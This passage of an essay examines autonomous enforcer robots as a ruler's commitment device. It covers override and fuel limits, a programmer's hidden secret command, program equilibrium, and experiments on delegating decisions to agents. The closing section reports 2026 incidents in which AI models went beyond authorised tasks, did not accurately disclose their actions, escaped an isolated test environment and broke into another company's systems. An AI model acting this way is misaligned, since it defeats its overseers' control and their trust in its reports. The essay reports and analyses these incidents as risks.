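The ruler may have means of control besides programming. He can delay activation until he is surer of the rule, but he has no threat in the meantime. Once the robots are active, he may still be able to stop them or limit the harm they do.

| Action | How soon it works | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding fuel, ammunition and repairs | Hours if the robots run on small batteries, weeks or months if they have reserves | The robots control their own supplies |
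| Destroying the robots | Hours, if he has heavy weapons nearby and soldiers willing to use them | The robots can defeat the soldiers |
| Changing the facts to which the program responds | Minutes to hours | The trigger depends on facts he cannot change |

The quickest way to keep the machine from firing is often to change the facts it acts on. At the parliament, the ruler could send police to keep people off the steps. This would not weaken his threat, because the police would only be helping people to comply. But he could also change the facts in order to give in. Suppose a machine shoots workers who stay at home on a working day, and it takes its working days from the official calendar. When a strike begins, the ruler can declare a public holiday, so that staying at home no longer triggers the machine. The workers know he would rather do this than have them shot, so they strike.

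The trigger and the stopping condition should both depend on something that the subjects can change and the ruler cannot. The crowd has a reason to leave if the machine stops when they do. If it stops when the government announces a settlement, they have a reason to stay until the announcement.

Any way the ruler can stop the robots within hours is in effect an override, and it brings back the hidden override problem. To make the threat fully believable, he would have to give the robots their own fuel, make them strong enough to survive an attack by his army and keep their sensors out of his reach. Most machines anyone is likely to build would therefore leave him some control beyond their programming, but the more credible he makes his threat, the less of that control he has.

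Slower ways of stopping the robots weaken the threat less. If the robots carry a month's fuel, the ruler cannot save a crowd that is already storming the building, so the crowd still has reason to fear them. But if the rule turns out to be bad, he can let the fuel run out. A program that mistook a weekly religious procession for an attack would make that mistake four or five times on a month's fuel, compared with about 260 times if it ran for five years. The main drawback is that opponents who know when the fuel runs out can wait until then.

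*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks that arise when AI agents interact. It suggests research on limiting the power to commit and on keeping humans in the loop. Limiting an enforcer's fuel is one way to limit commitment, and it removes only part of the ruler's threat. Putting a person in the loop could remove the threat entirely if that person would rather concede.

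### The people who write and check the program

The ruler asks for robots that keep everyone out, and an engineer decides how sure a robot must be that somebody is breaking in before it shoots. The ruler probably cannot read the program himself and may never learn that the engineer made this choice. If 1,000 people walk past each day and the robots mistake one in 100,000 for an intruder, they will shoot an innocent person about every 100 days. Demanding stronger evidence might reduce this to one in a million, or one person about every 1,000 days, but the robots would also miss more intruders.

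In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, the researcher Celso de Melo asks whether a search-and-rescue robot should prioritize local civilians or mission-critical assets. If the person who commissions the robot doesn't decide, the programmer must. Whoever may decide the matters an ordinary contract leaves open has a good deal of power, but with an autonomous enforcer much of that power passes to the programmers, who use it before anyone knows which of their decisions will matter.

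Programmers, like the ruler's other supporters, have the most bargaining power before the robots are activated. If they have been honest, they lose this power once the robots are running. But a dishonest programmer could build in a secret command and become more powerful than the ruler, who would believe that nobody could control the robots.

A second team could check the first team's work, but if its members found a secret command, they might keep quiet and use it. The ruler could divide the work so that no engineer understood the whole program. This would make a secret command harder to write, but it would also make honest mistakes harder to find. One team might program the robots to admit fire crews whenever the alarm rings, without knowing that another team has put the alarm button on an outside wall. Publishing the program would let many more people look for mistakes, but it would also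 let attackers see every exception.

### Programs that read one another

The rules discussed so far respond to what people do, but a program can also respond to another program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player gives a program to a computer, which runs them all. Each program serves both as a set of instructions and as a text that the other programs can read.

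In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Both do better if both allow it than if both refuse, but each does best by refusing while the other allows it. In a single ordinary round of this prisoner's dilemma, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse. Tennenholtz instead has each programmer submit a program that allows public use if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise.

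If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program refuses, and the player who switched does no better than if both had refused. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

The same idea could help the two governments that disputed a strait worth 10. They got 5 each if neither had a machine and nothing if both had machines that held out for 7. Each could instead submit a program that splits the income equally if the other program is identical and otherwise holds out for 7. If both do this, they get 5 each. A government that submits a more aggressive program ends up in a fight and gets 0, and one that submits a program that gives way gets 3. Both therefore have reason to keep to the equal split.

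Tennenholtz also proved that players can use programs like these to sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In the strait dispute, a government can always get 3 by giving way, so a split of 7 to 3 is also a program equilibrium. The two governments still have to bargain over which program to use, because if A submits a program that gives A 7 when the texts match, and B submits one that gives B 7, the texts do not match and the governments fight.

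Matching texts is also fragile, since one stray space stops two otherwise identical programs from matching. Programs could instead simulate one another and respond to the results. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that they cannot reach Tennenholtz's full range of outcomes this way unless they share random numbers.

Tennenholtz's players can trust the programs they read because one computer runs them all. Two governments with separate machines would still face the inspection problems of a treaty enforced by AI. The method would help even less against strikers, who have no program for the ruler's machine to read.

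### How people decide when they program in advance

A ruler who has to decide everything beforehand may decide differently from one who faces a crowd. Some early experiments bear on this, though none involve force.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, ran four experiments using bargaining games and a negotiation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money. The other can accept, or reject the offer and leave both with nothing. De Melo and his colleagues had two competing predictions. People might be less fair when acting through an agent, because it puts distance between them and the other person. Or they might be fairer, because someone who has to plan for every possible offer looks for a consistent rule and falls back on social norms. People turned out to be fairer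 when they programmed an agent to act for them. They were less fair when an agent represented the other person.

Planning ahead may matter more than using a machine. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) note in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that the 2018 experiments found the same increase in fairness when people simply stated in advance what they would do in each situation.

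De Melo, Marsella and Gratch studied self-driving cars in a follow-up, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). The 1,225 volunteers chose between running the air conditioning for their own comfort and leaving it off for the environment (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, 2019). Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that people cooperated more when they programmed the car, and that selfish short-term rewards mattered less to them. Gratch told the U.S. Army that the team had expected the opposite.

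*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, which apparently tested Chinese participants, also found more cooperation when people programmed the vehicle in advance. When participants could modify the system's decisions, they ended up cooperating more if its initial settings were more cooperative. The programmer who chooses those settings may therefore influence a ruler who believes he is deciding for himself.

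Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation in a different game. In groups of six, each person received 40 units of money and could contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. Eight of 12 groups succeeded when people played for themselves, compared with 20 of 23 when people chose or customised an agent to play for them. The researchers suggest that delegation can work as a commitment device, because people who delegate cannot abandon a plan halfway through. This is plausible, but a gap at least this large in delegation's favour would appear about one time in six even if delegation had no effect.

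Fernández Domingos and colleagues, however, cite negotiation experiments in which people designed agents more selfish than themselves. People's instructions may also be unstable. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that dealing with an artificial agent can change which negotiating tactics people endorse, often dramatically. A ruler who writes his program the week after a riot might likewise choose rules he would reject a year later.

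Deciding in advance might make a ruler more generous to those who obey and harsher to those who don't. De Melo and colleagues cite an analysis of many ultimatum experiments, which found that people who decide in advance make better offers but are more likely to reject unfair ones. Someone who rejects an offer gives up money to punish the other player, much as a ruler who uses force harms himself to punish his subjects.

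A ruler also has more power than most of the people in these experiments. In the impunity game, which de Melo and colleagues also used, the second player can reject an offer, but the first keeps his share anyway. People usually offer less in this game than in the ultimatum game, though they still offer something. A ruler with reliable robots is in a similar position to the first player, since his subjects can object to his rules but can't punish him for them.

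### AI agents that exceed their authority

An AI that understood the ruler's purpose might let a real fire crew into the parliament even if nobody had programmed an exception. It would also have to stay within its authority when nobody could correct it, and the evidence from 2026 on this is not encouraging.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose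 its actions.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. The designer of an enforcer would face the same trade-off. Robots would be useless if they stopped guarding a building when somebody blocked their path, but if they can get round every obstacle, they may also get round a limit their designers meant to keep.

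Other models have exceeded their limits. CBS News reports that two models OpenAI was testing over the summer escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

These incidents show that leading developers could not yet rely on their most capable models to stay within instructions. Most of the incidents come from companies' own tests, so they don't show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use, and the agents were working with software, not weapons.

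OpenAI was able to intervene when an agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It also says the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. If robots with no override went wrong outside a parliament, the ruler might notice just as quickly, but he would have to destroy them, wait for their fuel to run out or keep people away from them.
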